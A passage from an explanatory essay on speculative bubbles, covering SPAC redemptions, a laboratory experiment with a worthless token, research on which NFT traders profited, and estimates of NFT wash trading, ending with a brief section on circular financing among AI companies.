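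Before the merger, each shareholder can ask for the $10 back with interest and still keep the warrants. Suppose someone pays $10,000 for 1,000 shares and 500 warrants, then redeems the shares for $10,200 and sells the warrants for $1 each. The profit is $700, or 7%, whether or not the merger is a good one. If the shares are trading well above $10 before the merger, the investor can make more by selling them instead of redeeming them.

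The people who keep their shares bear the cost. Suppose a SPAC sells 10 million shares for $100 million, gives its founders 2.5 million shares for almost nothing and pays $5.5 million in fees. If nobody redeems, it brings $94.5 million to the merger, or $7.56 for each of its 12.5 million shares. If the owners of 6 million shares take their money back, $34.5 million is left for 6.5 million shares, or $5.31 each, because the cost of the founders' shares and the fees is spread over fewer investors. The warrants reduce the value of each share further if their owners use them.

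Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan analyzed this arrangement in *A Sober Look at SPACs*. They found that share prices fell after most mergers, and fell further where less cash backed each share. An early investor who redeemed did not have to predict when, or even whether, the price would fall, because the contract set the deadline and the trust account held the money.

Redemption works like a promise to buy back the share at a fixed price. NFT buyers rarely had such a promise, so early buyers who wanted to cash out generally had to find another buyer, as shareholders did in March 2000.

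### Experiments in which everyone knows the value

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell every participant exactly what an asset will pay, so nobody can defend a high price as a fair estimate. In the usual design, from 1988, participants trade an asset that pays a dividend for a fixed number of rounds, so its value falls steadily as fewer dividends remain. The price typically starts below that value, rises above it and crashes shortly before the last round. This happens partly because some participants don't understand that the value is falling.

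*Speculating in zero-value assets* (Holzknecht, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler test, *The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2013). Three players are offered an asset in turn, and each decides once whether to buy it. A buyer profits if the next player also buys, but the third player has nobody to sell to. Players don't know their position for certain, but each receives a private signal that makes some positions more likely than others.

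If there is a highest possible signal, a player who receives it knows they are last and should refuse to buy. By backward induction, the other two players should also refuse. If there is no highest signal, nobody can be sure of being last, and even perfectly rational players may buy.

Participants were more likely to buy when they were less likely to be last, and they always bought when they were certain not to be last. This is what deliberate riders would do. But a few bought even when they knew they were last. They may have been confused, or may have wanted to do the previous player a favor. Moinas and Pouget did not ask participants what they expected others to do, so we can't tell from their results whether buyers were counting on someone to buy knowingly in last place.

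### A worthless token whose price doubles

Holzknecht and colleagues put 470 students at the University of Innsbruck into groups of five and gave each student €12. In the first period, the members of each group could bid for a token at €0.01. The price doubled every period, to a maximum of €10.24 in period 11. If several people bid, the computer picked one at random to buy the token from the previous owner. The market closed after period 11, or earlier if nobody except the current owner wanted the token, and the last owner was left with it.

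In the baseline condition, everyone knew the token was worthless. A buyer at €0.16 would gain €0.16 by reselling at €0.32 and lose €0.16 otherwise, so buying made sense for anyone who thought a resale was more likely than not. If the market closed at €0.16, the last owner's loss paid for the €0.15 that earlier owners had gained in total, plus the first cent, which had gone to the experimenters.

In the other conditions, the token had a 1 in 46,656 chance of being worth €10, €30 or €100. That is the chance of rolling six sixes with six dice, so the token was worth at most about a fifth of a cent on average. Half the groups knew the odds, and the other half knew only that a prize was possible. Each group played one baseline market and three with a prize, for 376 markets in all.

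| Condition | Average last period with a sale | Price in that period, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly worthless | 5.18 | €0.16 |
| Tiny chance of a prize, odds known | 9.49 | €2.56 |
| Tiny chance of a prize, odds unknown | 10.34 | €5.12 |

After each decision, the students estimated the chance that the token had any value and predicted how many others would bid. In 87.2% of cases they expected at least one bidder in the next period. Each additional bidder a student expected more than doubled the odds that the student would bid. A rise of about 37 percentage points in the student's estimate of the chance that the token was valuable had the same effect.

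Telling students about the tiny chance of a prize made them expect about one more bidder than in the baseline condition, but it did not make them think the token was more likely to be valuable. They seem to have thought that the prize would tempt other people, and that was enough to raise the price. Groups that did not know the odds gave higher estimates of both the number of bidders and the chance that the token was valuable.

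Someone still had to be the last buyer. With an average last period of 10.34, at least a third of the markets with unknown odds must have reached period 11, where a student paid €10.24 for a token that nobody could buy from them. Some of those students were presumably gambling on the prize. Others may have been confused, since students still bid about 10% of the time when they expected neither a prize nor another bidder. The riders were right that somebody would buy at a foolish price, but none of them could tell in advance when such buyers would run out.

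The experiment is better evidence about foresight than about selling in time. Owners could not choose when to sell, because the token went back on sale every period and chance decided which bidder got it. The students' only real decision was when to stop bidding. The sums were small, and the students had little else to do during the session, although a group that stopped early could go home sooner with the same money. Unlike the students, real traders don't know the highest price in advance, which could make them bolder.

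When a group had already played other markets, prices moved closer to zero in the baseline markets, where the token's value was certain, but not in the markets with a possible prize. NFT buyers in 2021 were more like the groups that knew a prize was possible but not how likely it was. There was some evidence that students who reasoned more steps ahead about other people's choices were less likely to bid, and that those who did better on a short test of careful thinking earned slightly more. Holzknecht and colleagues suggest that in this game, predicting other people's mistakes was more profitable than knowing what the token was worth.

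## How the winners in NFT trading made their money

A hedge fund in 1999 had to buy technology shares at the market price, so it could profit from the bubble only by choosing the right shares and selling them in time. People who minted NFTs often paid far less than others would pay a day later, so an NFT trader could profit by buying cheaply, by selling at the right moment, or both. Researchers have used blockchain records to measure how much each contributed to traders' profits.

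### Three owners of a Bored Ape

In April 2021 the first buyers of Bored Ape Yacht Club NFTs paid 0.08 ETH each, then about $160, according to Oh and colleagues. In February 2022 the cheapest one on offer cost 93 ETH, or about $255,000. BeInCrypto's floor price for June 2026 was 9.05 ETH, or $14,828. Ignoring fees, three owners would have done as follows:

| Owner | Paid | Received, or value in June 2026 | Result in ETH | Result in dollars |
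|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minted, then sold in February 2022 | 0.08 ETH | 93 ETH | about 1,160 times the price paid | about 1,590 times |
| Minted and still holds | 0.08 ETH | 9.05 ETH | 113 times | 93 times |
| Bought in February 2022 and still holds | 93 ETH | 9.05 ETH | 90% loss | 94% loss |

Minters didn't need to sell near the top to do extremely well. The minter who kept the token has one worth about 9 ETH, 113 times the purchase price, and a sale at 10 ETH on the way up would have returned 125 times. The sale in February 2022 brought in 93 ETH, about ten times what the kept token is worth. The late buyer could make money only if someone soon paid more than 93 ETH.

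Waiting until February 2022 to sell isn't clear evidence of skill either. A minter who sold at 93 ETH had probably passed up chances to sell at 1, 10 and 50 ETH, which would have been much easier for someone who believed the apes would keep their value than for someone who expected a crash.

The Bored Apes are famous because their price rose so much, which makes them a poor guide to what minters usually earned. Oh and colleagues studied 692 collections, only half of which sold out. By the end of March 2022, 54% of minted tokens had never been resold.

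Some of the largest dollar gains also came from the rising price of ETH. Huang and Goetzmann describe a collector who bought the artwork *VR.Girl* on SuperRare in December 2019 for 12.2 ETH, or $1,500, and sold it in May 2021 for 115 ETH, or $297,100. The artwork's price rose almost 200-fold in dollars but only about ninefold in ETH. If the collector had kept the 12.2 ETH instead, it would have been worth about $31,500 by then, 21 times its 2019 value.

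### Why experienced traders earned more

Oh and colleagues tested whether experienced traders did better than others, using nearly every blockchain transaction in their 692 collections up to 31 March 2022. They called a wallet experienced if it had already minted from, and traded in, enough different collections. By the end of the period, this meant minting from at least 6 and trading in at least 11. About 16,000 wallets qualified, which was 3% of the total, and they accounted for 26% of trading volume.

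The comparison changes a great deal depending on which trades one matches with which. All the returns below are in ETH and after fees.

| Trades compared | Experienced wallets' extra return per trade |
|---|---|
| All trades | −4.6 points |
| Trades held for the same length of time | +9.3 points |
| Trades with the same purchase and sale dates | +8.6 points |
| Same dates, and both NFTs minted or both bought from another owner | −2.2 points |
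| Minted NFTs only, same dates | −6.2 points |
| NFTs bought from other owners only, same dates | +4.4 points |

Experienced wallets earned less on the average trade because they sold sooner, while prices were still rising. Among trades held equally long, they earned 9.3 points more. Their advantage is almost as large among trades bought and sold on the same dates, where timing the overall market can't make a difference, so they seem to have had little skill at timing it.

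The advantage disappears when minted NFTs are compared only with other minted NFTs. Minting was so profitable that people who minted a lot came out ahead. *Digital Veblen Goods* (Oh, Rosen and Zhang, 2023), a later version of the same study, found that people who resold minted NFTs earned 194.6% on the ETH they spent, while people who resold NFTs bought from other owners earned 38.2%.

Suppose two wallets earn these average returns, but one spends 60% of its ETH on mints and the other 40%. The first earns about 132% and the second about 101%. The 31-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how much they spent on mints.

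In the mints themselves, experienced wallets earned about 12 points more than other minters before fees on matched dates, but less after fees. They usually waited until most of a collection had sold, when it was fairly clear that it would sell out, and the collections they chose were much more likely to succeed. But many other buyers arrived at the same late stage and bid up the gas fees, so experienced wallets paid more in fees than they gained by choosing better collections.

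In secondary sales, experienced wallets gained 4.4 points by getting slightly higher prices than others selling NFTs from the same collection on the same day. Oh and colleagues found no sign that the wallets' owners chose better collections or dates. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because experienced wallets did slightly worse than others when the calculation includes unsold NFTs, though that result depends on how those NFTs are valued.

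Returns calculated only from sales can overstate traders' profits, because traders choose which tokens to sell. Suppose a wallet mints ten tokens at 0.05 ETH each, sells three at 0.20 ETH and keeps seven. Its return on the tokens it sold is 300%. If the other seven are worth 0.15 ETH each, its total return is 230%. If they later drop to 0.01 ETH, its total return falls to 34%. When Oh, Rosen and Zhang included estimates for unsold tokens, minting still beat buying from other owners. But their data stop in March 2022, before most of the fall in sales, so those tokens are probably worth far less today than they estimated.

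### Why issuers charged so little

Tokens often resold for several times the mint price, but Oh and colleagues argue that many issuers were right not to charge more. They treat NFTs as Veblen goods, which people want partly because other people want them, like luxury watches. Demand for such goods can collapse if the seller raises the price a little too far.

Suppose 15,000 collectors are each considering buying one token from a collection of 10,000. Each would pay 0.02 ETH for the picture alone, plus 0.01 ETH for every 1,000 people who try to buy a token. A token is then worth 0.17 ETH to each of them if all 15,000 try to buy one, and 0.02 ETH if nobody does.

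The collectors must decide whether to buy before they know how many others will try to. If any number from zero to 15,000 seems equally likely, each expects 7,500 to try and values a token at 0.095 ETH. At a price of 0.09 ETH, they all try to buy. The collection sells out, and the 5,000 who missed out would pay up to 0.17 ETH. At a price of 0.10 ETH, nobody buys because each collector fears that the others won't.

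An issuer in this position can't charge the 0.17 ETH that the tokens will fetch later. The more general model in *Digital Veblen Goods* builds on economist Gary Becker's 1991 explanation of why popular restaurants keep queues instead of raising prices. In the model, any successful mint attracts more buyers than there are tokens, so people who get one can resell at a profit.

The evidence fits this account quite well. Most collections either sold out or sold less than a fifth of their tokens, with few in between. If demand varied smoothly and issuers set prices to match it, many collections should have sold about half or three quarters. It was also hard to predict from a collection's features whether it would sell out or sell very little.

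Oh and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper that part of the profit from minting may be a reward for risk. Early minters couldn't be sure that a collection would sell out, and tokens from collections that didn't sell out tended to trade below the mint price. Issuers may also have accepted a low mint price in the hope of earning royalties on later sales, but few earned much this way. Royalties averaged 9% of the money a collection raised, and the median was 1%.

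Whichever explanation is right, a minter can profit even if the resale price is reasonable. For example, a fan who buys a concert ticket for $80 and resells it for $200 profits because the organiser set a low price, not because of a bubble.

### Traders who resold within a day

Many people minted NFTs only to resell them. Oh and colleagues call the most active traders scalpers, after people who resell concert tickets. By the end of the data, a wallet needed at least 99 transactions to count as a scalper. Only 12,874 of the 541,956 wallets did, but they made half of all trades. The definition uses only the number of trades, so it doesn't guarantee that scalpers made money.

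Scalpers sold 41.5% of the minted NFTs they resold within a day of minting, compared with 28.8% for everyone else. They earned 12.8 percentage points more per trade than other wallets on the same dates, nearly all of it because they minted more often. The researchers Oh, Rosen and Zhang found no sign that scalpers had special access to mints or private information about which collections would succeed. Issuers could reserve a sale for approved wallets, so some other minters may have had special access.

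A trader who holds a token for one day has to guess whether it will still be popular tomorrow, but the risk that the whole market will crash within the year hardly matters to them. Such traders can make money throughout a boom and stop when new collections no longer sell out, without forming an opinion about what an NFT is worth.

### Selling near the peak of a short run-up

The best evidence for skilled selling comes from a study of much shorter price movements. *NFT Bubbles* (Barbon and Ranaldo, 2023) covers about 15 million trades by 1.3 million wallets in the 1,000 most heavily traded collections on OpenSea. The data run from January 2021 to September 2022, which includes part of the bust.

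They adapted the method that Greenwood and colleagues used for US industries but shortened the period from two years to one day. They defined a run-up as a rise of at least 100% in a collection's average sale price within 24 hours, with at least 10 ETH of trading in the 48 hours around it, and a crash as a fall of more than 40% in the following 24 hours. They found 1,017 run-ups, and about 52% of them crashed. As in the stock market, crashes were more likely when prices had been volatile and their rise had accelerated.

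These events differ from the NFT boom as a whole. Barbon and Ranaldo found that the overall movement of the NFT market explained very little of what happened to any one collection. Some of the smaller run-ups may also reflect changes in which tokens sold. If three common tokens sell for 0.2 ETH each and a rare one sells for 1.4 ETH, the average price is 0.5 ETH. If only common tokens sell an hour later, the average drops to 0.2 ETH, although no token has lost value. The typical run-up probably had more sales than this example, since an average of 1,300 wallets took part.

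Barbon and Ranaldo then asked whether the same wallets kept winning. A wallet's profit in one run-up helped predict its profit in the next, with a coefficient of 0.21. A wallet that earned 50 points more than average in one run-up would tend to earn about 10 points more than average in the next. Pure luck would produce a coefficient of about zero, so some wallets probably had a lasting advantage, but most of a wallet's success did not carry over.

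Barbon and Ranaldo called a wallet sophisticated if it had taken part in at least five earlier run-ups and had made an average profit of more than 25% in the last five. These wallets averaged 22 trades in the run-ups, compared with 3 for the others, and they were older and more active elsewhere on the blockchain. Their average profit was 95%, compared with 69% for the others. Part of that gap comes from the selection method, because Barbon and Ranaldo chose the wallets for their high profits and then included some of those same profits in the average.

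They also gave each wallet a timing score for every run-up that crashed. The score for a purchase is the number of hours between it and the price peak, minus 12. The score for a sale is 12 minus the number of hours between it and the peak. Someone who buys 20 hours before the peak and sells 3 hours after it gets 8 points for the purchase and 9 for the sale, or 17 in total. Someone who buys 4 hours before the peak and sells 16 hours after it gets −8 and −4, or −12 in total.

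Barbon and Ranaldo ranked the wallets in each crash by score, from 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest. Sophisticated wallets averaged about 52 and the others just under 50. About half of this 2-point advantage came from buying early and half from selling near the peak. With 214,855 scores in the sample, the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. Whether a wallet was sophisticated explains about 0.1% of the differences in rank.

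The score is also crude. A purchase 20 hours after the peak scores as highly as one 20 hours before it. Scores add up over trades, so a wallet with ten well-timed trades scores ten times as much as a wallet with one trade timed the same way. Above all, the score covers only the 24 hours on either side of a peak, so it can't show whether anyone left the NFT market before the slump of 2022.

### Choosing run-ups that lasted

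Sophisticated wallets seem to have been better at choosing which run-ups to join than at choosing when to sell. Barbon and Ranaldo found that when the share of sophisticated wallets in a run-up was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of a crash was about 4 percentage points lower, after allowing for volatility and other features of the price. They don't claim that these wallets prevented crashes, since the wallets may have avoided run-ups that looked likely to fail.

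This differs from what we would expect under Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, since the presence of traders riding a bubble does not signal safety. The wallets Barbon and Ranaldo studied did best in collections whose price kept rising.

To test whether such signals could be profitable, they used the run-ups of 2021 to estimate the chance of a crash and applied the results to those of 2022. A hypothetical investor who put 1 ETH into each run-up with a lower estimated crash risk than the 2021 median, and sold a day later, would have gained 19 ETH using price and trading data alone, and 50 ETH using wallet data as well. Buying the riskier run-ups instead would have lost 133 ETH and 164 ETH, respectively.

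The calculation uses average sale prices, with no mention of fees. If about half of the 539 run-ups in 2022 qualified, a 2.5% commission and a typical 5% royalty would have taken about 24 of the 50 ETH. The signals would have been more useful for avoiding losses than for making large profits.

### Buyers who saw the downturn late

In late 2021, NFT sellers had many buyers who were looking at inflated prices. In August 2021, visible sale prices on SuperRare were on average 82% higher than Huang and Goetzmann's corrected estimates. Their corrected index began to fall sharply after September, while the index based on completed sales did not peak until October and then fell more slowly.

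Buyers who judged the market by completed sales seem to have responded too little when prices fell. Trading on SuperRare rose after prices rose, and rose more when visible prices overstated the market's gains. When prices were falling, this overstatement weakened the response to the decline, so people kept buying. This helped anyone who sold in the autumn of 2021, whether or not they foresaw the fall.

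Huang and Goetzmann found that buyers earned higher returns if they bid across a wide range of prices, which probably meant they knew more about the whole market, or if they often bought below the asking price. But more than 80% of the advantage of bidding across a wide range disappeared when the researchers counted unsold works. People who had bought many works before earned less than newcomers on the works they sold. That gap shrank, and could have been due to chance, once the researchers included unsold works. They think experienced owners were more willing to sell at a loss.

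Huang and Goetzmann also followed short-term speculators, whom they defined as people with more than seven purchases that they resold or put up for sale within a month. In mid-2020, speculators made more than half of all purchases on SuperRare. Their share then dropped quickly, apart from two spikes in 2021 that came from a few very active accounts. Some speculators kept buying after the downturn in 2022. The drop may mean that speculators became cautious early, or that many new collectors entered the market.

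News coverage brought in more buyers. White, Wilkoff and Yildiz (2022), in *The role of the media in speculative markets*, compared almost 26,000 articles with 7.6 million trades from 2017 to 2021. They classed 41% of the articles as positive, 50% as neutral and only 9% as negative. People traded and minted more after a day with more news, and new buyers arrived.

Yet sellers earned lower returns on the day after news, and prices became less volatile. White and colleagues conclude that journalists mostly informed readers about a risky market instead of hyping it. Their evidence is weaker on whether readers benefited, because they measured what sellers earned, not how buyers fared afterwards. They also warn that the effects may not last beyond a week. Coverage peaked at nearly 12,000 articles in the last quarter of 2021, when the corrected prices on SuperRare were already falling.

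Many people who bought NFTs seem to have still needed a buyer for them. In 2021, more than 774,000 wallets in the sample bought an NFT and about 376,000 sold one, so at least half of the buying wallets sold nothing that year.

### Lucky minters who kept buying

Success may have made people want more NFTs without making them better traders. *Personal Experience Effects across Markets* (Sun, 2023) tests this by comparing minters who got a valuable token by chance with others in the same collection. Minters can't choose which token they get, and in most collections a few tokens have rare features and sell for more, so the comparison should show the effect of luck alone.

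Sun studied 4,846 collections and about a million wallets. People who happened to get a rare token later minted more often, spent more on mints and bought more from other owners. They also bid about 25% more for NFTs from the same collection. But they made no more from trading than people who got common tokens. In collections that later had a bubble, the lucky minters bought more than they sold in the early stages and paid higher prices.

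Extra wealth doesn't fully explain this effect. It was stronger among people who had not yet sold their rare token, and among people with more money in their wallets, who had gained less relative to what they already had. Sun thinks people repeat what has worked for them before. The effect was largest for new wallets and almost disappeared after a few good mints.

These results make it harder to interpret the success of experienced traders, because some of the wallets that Oh and colleagues called experienced may belong to people who kept trading because they got lucky early on. Sun also found that the number of new investors rose and fell with NFT prices, and suggests that a shortage of newcomers may have helped to end the boom. Sun's draft is preliminary, and the finding about newcomers is only a correlation, unlike the comparison of lucky and unlucky minters.

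### What buyers said they wanted

People's own accounts of why they bought NFTs are scarce. CoinGecko's *2022 NFT Survey Report* (2022) reports a Twitter poll held from 30 March to 2 April 2022, when many NFT prices were still high. Asked why they bought or traded NFTs, 42.2% of 502 respondents chose "to flip & earn", 25.6% wanted to collect them, and 25.4% wanted them for their uses, such as access to a game.

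About half of those who answered a separate question had sold at least one NFT, but only 7.1% had sold them all. When asked whether they thought they had made a profit, 43.3% of 480 respondents said yes, 33.8% said no and 22.9% said they didn't care and were holding on.

CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, warns that the poll is not representative. It reached people who follow the company, and over half said they were keen crypto traders before they bought NFTs. Nobody checked the reported profits, and some respondents probably counted gains on tokens they still owned.

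The poll also doesn't show how many people were riding a bubble. Someone who plans to resell an NFT may think the price is fair and will rise further, like Ben in the earlier example of investors who disagree. To identify the people who were knowingly riding a bubble, the pollsters would have had to ask whether, when they bought, they thought the price was too high.

### How the studies fit together

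Low purchase prices explain most of the gains that researchers have measured. Buying at mint added more than 100 percentage points to the average return on a trade. Experienced traders had an advantage of only 4.4 points in secondary sales, and even that may disappear when unsold tokens are included. Barbon and Ranaldo found skilled timing and Oh and colleagues did not, but the two studies looked for it over different periods.

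Oh and colleagues matched trades by date, so a trader who sold at the best hour of a given day would appear in their results to have gotten a good price. They found a small advantage of this kind in secondary sales. Barbon and Ranaldo measured timing by the hour and also found a small advantage. Both results could reflect the same modest skill at choosing when to sell within a span of hours, which doesn't require predicting the market months ahead.

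Barbon and Ranaldo also picked successful wallets by past profits, while Oh and colleagues picked them by past activity. Frequent traders can still trade badly, so it isn't surprising that the wallets chosen for profits did somewhat better afterwards. The different definitions may not fully explain why the two studies' findings conflict on whether good traders could choose good collections in the secondary market.

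Neither definition fits someone who deliberately rides a bubble, sells everything once and stays out. Suppose someone minted ten Bored Apes, sold them all in early 2022 and never bought another NFT. This person would have too few run-ups to count as sophisticated and too few collections to count as experienced. If many people made a fortune this way, both studies would have counted them as ordinary traders.

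Even a study designed to find investors who profited from NFTs while expecting a collapse would be limited, because wallet records don't show what traders believed. Checking whether sellers spent the proceeds on other NFTs would help, but the blockchain doesn't show what happens to money after it reaches a bank.

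## How much NFT trading was faked

The studies of traders' profits rely on recorded sales, some of which were wash trades, where the buyer and seller were the same person or worked together. One person can hold several wallets, so researchers have to infer wash trades from patterns of trading. Their estimates differ because they look for different patterns.

### Four filters

The data analyst known as Hildobby, who works at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, devised a widely used method for detecting fake NFT trades. It marks a trade as fake if the trade matches any one of four filters, which *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* (Alsie L., 2022) describes.

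| A trade counts as fake if | Genuine trades it can catch | Fake trades it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer and seller are the same wallet | Hardly any | Any trade between two wallets |
| The same two wallets also traded that NFT in the other direction | An owner who sells, regrets it and buys back | Three wallets trading in a circle |
| One wallet bought the same NFT three or more times | A dealer who keeps buying and reselling it | A chain of new wallets |
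| One wallet first sent ETH to both buyer and seller, or one of them first funded the other | Friends who set up each other's wallets | Wallets funded through an exchange |

Alsie L. acknowledges the problem with dealers but thinks such cases are rare. The last filter ignores about 500 addresses that belong to exchanges, because otherwise any two customers of the same exchange would look like accomplices, but this also gives wash traders an easy way to hide.

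### Following the loops and the money

La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *A Game of NFTs*, searched Ethereum's records up to 18 January 2022 for NFTs that had returned to a wallet that once owned them. They found 905,562, but most had returned for innocent reasons. Exchanges and games handle many people's tokens, and owners often move tokens between wallets without payment. Removing these cases left 13,156 NFTs.

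The researchers then looked for evidence that the wallets in each loop were working together. They checked whether every wallet ended up with the same amount of money as before, apart from transaction fees, whether one account had funded the wallets beforehand, and whether the money went to one account afterwards. They confirmed 12,413 cases, including some in which a wallet traded with itself. In about 60% of them, two wallets traded back and forth.

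A wash trader who always sells to a new wallet never completes a loop. La Morgia and colleagues chose not to look for such chains of sales because they are almost indistinguishable from ordinary trading. Von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues did look for them in *NFT Wash Trading* (2022), counting any NFT that passed through several wallets within 12 hours while its price changed by no more than 5%. This method can also flag an honest buyer who resells at the purchase price.

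Tošić and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Surface*, examined the wallets' full transaction history, including payments unrelated to NFTs. In seven well-known collections, they found much more wash trading than earlier methods had, up to 24% of the total even without Meebits, the worst affected. The extra data can reveal hidden links between wallets, but it can also turn up more coincidental ones.

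None of these methods can show why someone traded. In the OG:Crystals collection, each sale gave the token new features that could make it more valuable. La Morgia and colleagues found an owner who sold tokens to other wallets and got them back for free, apparently to add these features.

### The test of leading digits

Another test checks the first digits of all the prices together. In many large sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Benford's law gives the share that begins with the digit N as log₁₀(1 + 1/N). Invented numbers often don't fit this pattern, so *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) used it to look for fake trades on cryptocurrency exchanges.

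Barbon and Ranaldo found no significant departure from Benford's law in their OpenSea prices, but Tošić and colleagues cite an earlier study that found NFT prices generally didn't fit the law. The test can't identify individual fake trades, and it easily misses small amounts of fakery. Barbon and Ranaldo's filters marked 0.23% of their sales as fake. Even if every one of those prices had begun with a 9, the share of prices beginning with 9 would have risen only from about 4.6% to 4.8%. The test can also wrongly suggest fakery when many genuine sales are at about the same price, such as 0.08 ETH.

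### Estimates by marketplace

Barbon and Ranaldo report results from the Hildobby method for the five largest marketplaces between February 2021 and February 2023.

| Marketplace | Total volume | Wash volume | Wash share of volume | Wash share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSea | $32.8 billion | $0.76 billion | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| LooksRare | $26.6 billion | $26.1 billion | 98.0% | 23.6% |
| X2Y2 | $4.0 billion | $3.4 billion | 85.3% | 21.3% |
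| CryptoPunks | $2.5 billion | $0.03 billion | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Blur | $1.3 billion | $0.14 billion | 10.8% | 1.5% |

Wash trades made up about 45% of NFT trading volume but only about 1% of trades. LooksRare and X2Y2 accounted for 97% of the fake volume. On LooksRare, the average wash trade was for about $957,000 and the average genuine trade was for about $6,000.

The estimate for LooksRare is fairly secure because analysts using different methods found that most of its volume was fake. The data company CryptoSlam put the share at 98% in February 2022 (Sraders 2022, *What an NFT ‘vampire attack’ on OpenSea shows about competition in Web3*). Using a stricter method, La Morgia and colleagues found 85% in the marketplace's first days. For OpenSea they found 0.5%, about a fifth of the Hildobby figure, though their data end about a year earlier.

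### Why fake trading paid

LooksRare opened on 10 January 2022 and charged a 2% fee, slightly less than OpenSea's. Each day it divided a fixed number of its own tokens, called LOOKS, among traders in proportion to their trading volume that day.

Suppose a marketplace charges a 2% fee, has $10 million of genuine trading a day, and gives out tokens worth $2 million a day in proportion to trading volume. Someone passes an NFT back and forth between their own wallets until the day's sales add up to $20 million. The fees cost $400,000, but this person has two thirds of the day's volume and receives $1.33 million of tokens, for a profit of about $930,000 before gas fees.

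Other people will copy the scheme, which increases the volume and shrinks each trader's share of the tokens. The scheme stops being profitable when total volume reaches $100 million, because the fees on that amount equal the $2 million of rewards. By then, 90% of the trading is fake. With a 15% fee, it would stop being profitable at about $13 million. La Morgia and colleagues suggest that this is why they found no wash trading on Foundation, a marketplace that charged 15%.

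On LooksRare, two accounts traded the same NFT eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ETH. They paid about $388,000 in fees and received LOOKS tokens worth $1.49 million, a profit of $1.1 million. Of the 457 LooksRare schemes whose rewards La Morgia and colleagues could trace, 365 made money, with an average gain of about $1.06 million. The average may be too high, because traders could have earned some of the tokens on other trades.

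The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis describes two wallets that sold the same three NFTs to each other from January to May 2022. The wallets started with $2.4 million, paid $114.6 million in fees and earned tokens worth $185.5 million, partly by depositing their tokens with the marketplace. Neither wallet sold any of the three NFTs to anyone else.

These traders needed someone to buy their reward tokens, but they didn't need to deceive an NFT buyer. By late March 2022, LOOKS had fallen more than 70% from its January high, so people who bought the tokens near the top probably paid for much of the profit. LooksRare's anonymous founders told Sraders that the rewards were meant for genuine users and that they had taken steps against abuse. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found that many people kept exploiting the system after LooksRare raised its fees and limited the daily rewards.

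According to The Block, wash trading fell from 36.2% of Ethereum NFT volume on 1 January 2023 to 1.8% on two days in January 2024, after LooksRare and X2Y2 began to phase out some rewards.

### Faking sales to raise a price

Someone who fakes sales to raise an NFT's price has to find a real buyer who believes the sales were genuine. These traders work on a smaller scale and try harder to hide, often by funding new wallets through exchanges, according to the news site Forkast. La Morgia and colleagues describe a trader who bought an NFT for 0.99 ETH and used three wallets to raise its price to 12.5 ETH over about two months. An outsider then paid 14.85 ETH, and the trader made more than $44,000 after fees.

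Most attempts were less successful. On the three marketplaces without rewards that La Morgia and colleagues examined, wash traders had not sold the NFT to an outsider in about 65% of cases. About half of the sales to outsiders lost money after fees. The average profit was 1.72 ETH and the average loss was 0.65 ETH. NFT prices rose for much of this period, so some of the profitable wash traders would probably have made money without faking trades.

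Chainalysis' *The 2022 Crypto Crime Report* (2022) identified 262 users who had each sold NFTs more than 25 times to wallets they had funded. Of these, 110 made a total of $8.9 million, or about $81,000 each, and 152 lost a total of $416,984, or about $2,700 each. The busiest seller, with 830 such sales, lost $8,383. Chainalysis calculated profits by subtracting gas fees from what outside buyers paid, but did not subtract the cost of buying the NFTs, so the real profits were probably smaller. It also counted only trades in ETH and an equivalent token.

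Fake sales may not have raised prices much. Von Wachter and colleagues found that the next sale after a suspected wash trade was on average 30.5% higher. But after accounting for other influences, such as a collection's age, they found no statistically significant effect of wash trading in most collections.

### Wash trading and crashes

Barbon and Ranaldo estimate that a collection with 10 ETH of wash trading before a run-up was about 15 percentage points more likely to crash than one with none, after allowing for volatility, the presence of sophisticated wallets and other features. Wash trading was also associated with fewer tokens changing hands and a more volatile price in the following 24 hours. It had no clear link to another measure of thin trading, how far the price moved for a given amount of trading.

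Barbon and Ranaldo think wash trading may have contributed to the crashes, but they don't claim it caused them. Wash traders may prefer collections that are already hyped and likely to crash. The filters may also flag genuine traders who rush to buy and resell the same NFTs, which probably happens most in the frenzy before a crash. A stronger test would compare similar collections before and after a marketplace made wash trading more expensive.

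### How much of the boom was fake

Most of the fake volume came after the boom of 2021. Alsie L. reports that wash trades rarely exceeded 10% of Ethereum NFT volume before 2022, then peaked at over 80% in January 2022 and averaged 58% for the year. La Morgia and colleagues found $3.4 billion of wash trading up to 18 January 2022, but 97% of it was on LooksRare, which had been open for about a week. The remaining $88 million was about 0.3% of trading on other marketplaces. Von Wachter and colleagues found that wash trading made up 2.2% of volume in the 52 largest collections up to November 2021, and consider this a minimum.

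Fake trades therefore probably made up between 1% and 10% of NFT volume in 2021. Even if the share was as high as the 24% that Tošić and colleagues found in some collections, and all trading in 2020 was genuine, real volume grew about 200-fold in 2021, instead of 260-fold. Fake trading was more misleading in early 2022, when it kept total volume high while genuine trading fell.

Wash trading probably explains even less of the rise in prices. Most of it was meant to earn tokens, and it became common only after the CryptoPunks floor price had peaked. The long rise in art prices that Huang and Goetzmann measured took place on SuperRare, where La Morgia and colleagues found only 30 wash-traded NFTs, worth 0.24% of the marketplace's volume. Some collections were exceptions, such as Meebits, where wash trades made up 78% of the volume, so its sales history is a poor guide to what real buyers would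 pay.

Fake bids may have mattered more than fake sales. An owner could use a second wallet to bid for their own NFT and push a real buyer to offer more. Von Wachter and colleagues suspect this was common, but they studied only completed sales and transfers, so their figures don't include fake bids.

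## How AI companies finance their own customers

A wash trader sells an NFT to a wallet that the trader has funded. Some AI companies also fund their own buyers, although the buyer and seller are separate companies and real goods change hands, mostly chips and computing time. In this arrangement, called circular financing, one company funds another and trades with it, so part of the money returns as revenue. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, warned about circular financing in its June 2026 annual report. The BIS described deals that mix equity, debt and supply contracts, according to Quartz (2026). For instance, a chipmaker or cloud company takes a stake in an AI developer, which then commits to buying the investor's chips or computing time for years.

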